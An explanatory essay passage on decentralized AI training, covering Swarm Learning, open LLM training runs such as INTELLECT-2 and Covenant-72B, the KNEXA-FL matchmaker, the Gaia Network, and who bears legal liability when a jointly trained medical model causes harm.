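Swarm Learning is good evidence that hospitals can do without a permanent coordinator for averaging, but weaker evidence that they can do without authority. A company supplied the software, the members controlled admission, and the research team chose the task and the model. The blockchain kept strangers out, so the researchers did not need to test whether payments or boycotts would keep strangers honest.

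### Training runs open to strangers

Developers of large language models have gone further in opening training to people they do not know. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers from 30 independent providers. In 2025, INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, learned from answers that outsiders generated, and the company's software checked that they had used the assigned model. Nous Research began training on its Psyche network the same year, using a program on the Solana blockchain to coordinate the participants.

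The Templar project used payment more directly for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. Machines called validators tested how much each participant's update improved the model, and participants earned cryptocurrency according to their scores. The validators also influenced which updates entered the model, so a participant could not rely on its neighbours to accept its work.

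In all these projects, the developers wrote the original code and chose the model's design and training text, while the participants mainly supplied computing power. Admission ranged from selected providers to anyone with the right equipment, but a central program or a group of validators still judged the work. A checker can repeat part of a computation on known text to see whether a participant did it, but can't do this with a hospital's private records without seeing them.

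### A matchmaker that never sees the models

KNEXA-FL, the system described in *Learning to Collaborate* (Singh, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues, 2026), is a compromise between a server and free choice of neighbours. A central matchmaker decides which participants should learn from each other but never receives their models. Each participant sends it a profile with its model type, recent performance and a summary of its data. The matchmaker predicts which pairs will be useful, and sometimes tries a pair whose usefulness is uncertain to improve its predictions. One partner then sends the other its answers to a shared set of problems, and the recipient trains on them and reports how much it improved.

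The researchers at Fujitsu tested this with six small language models that wrote computer programs. Models that trained alone solved an average of 2.2% of problems on their first attempt, compared with 8.9% for random pairs and 13.3% for pairs chosen by the matchmaker. Pairing participants whose data differed most gave only 6.7%, although that test used fewer rounds.

Singh and colleagues also report that central training collapsed from 18.3% to 2.0%, but the peak comes from a run with six participants and the final score from another run with four. The comparison therefore does not show where the six-participant version would have ended, and that version's peak was higher than the matchmaker's final result. With one random seed and so few participants, the results are encouraging but far from conclusive.

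The matchmaker could discourage free riding, because partners who send useless answers should receive poor reports and fewer matches. But it relies on participants to describe themselves and their gains truthfully. A hospital that wanted to keep a good partner could exaggerate how much it had learned, and Singh and colleagues did not test such lies. Their design also assumes that the matchmaker can be trusted, though it could favour some members without handling any model.

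### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network is a proposal to let participants decide for themselves whom to believe. It would resemble the web, with models in place of pages. Each participant would host a probabilistic model of something it knows well, such as a farm or a variety of maize. It would publish its estimates of particular quantities, such as average yield, without the data behind them. Others could use these estimates as starting assumptions for their own models, so participants would exchange beliefs rather than the parameters of identical neural networks.

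Each recipient would measure how much a contribution reduced the free energy of its own model, which roughly means how much better the model explained the evidence, and credit the contributor accordingly. It would also choose how much weight to give each source, so two participants could get different combined estimates of the same yield. The network would keep all earlier contributions so that participants could go back and discount a source that turned out to be unreliable. The designers argue that good information would prevail because false claims would eventually conflict with observations.

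Digital Gaia built a prototype in 2023 for farming and conservation projects, including some in Colombia. Local models of pieces of land exchanged estimates and predicted the effects of different practices. The prototype did not include the payment system or the trust models, the parts meant to keep participants honest. The designers have not yet developed ways to detect collusion, and they expect to need conventional governance for a long time. Somebody would also have to maintain common definitions, because estimates of "yield" are useful to others only if everyone means the same thing by the word.

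### Who answers for harm

Suppose a jointly trained model misses a tumour and a patient dies. If a coordinator chose, tested and released the model, the patient's family at least knows whom to approach first, and the coordinator may have kept earlier versions and records that help to explain the error. In a peer-to-peer network, the hospital may have used a local model that nobody else ever held, influenced by updates from hospitals it has never dealt with. Avent and colleagues ask who must find the fault, and in a case like this the answer also bears on who must pay compensation.

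Someone can be legally responsible for a model even if no single party made it. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats anyone who markets a product under their own name, or develops one for their own use, as a manufacturer. If several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. It is less clear whether a hospital that sent one update to a neighbour has helped to manufacture the neighbour's model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so strangers who trained a free model may not be liable under the directive.

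Signed records of who sent what, as in Taherpour and Wang's system, would help trace a fault. But secure aggregation deliberately hides individual updates, and keeping them for investigators would create a new collection of private information. Even with a complete record, investigators might not be able to identify a culprit, because the fault could come from a combination of updates that were each harmless alone.

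A group of hospitals can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing, before training starts, who will test each version and who will compensate patients. The hospital that uses a model on its own patients is the natural choice to test it, since it can test the exact copy it will use. A shared insurance fund could pay the compensation. Whoever takes responsibility for the whole group will want the power to inspect members' work and to stop a bad model from being used, and a coordinator has both powers.
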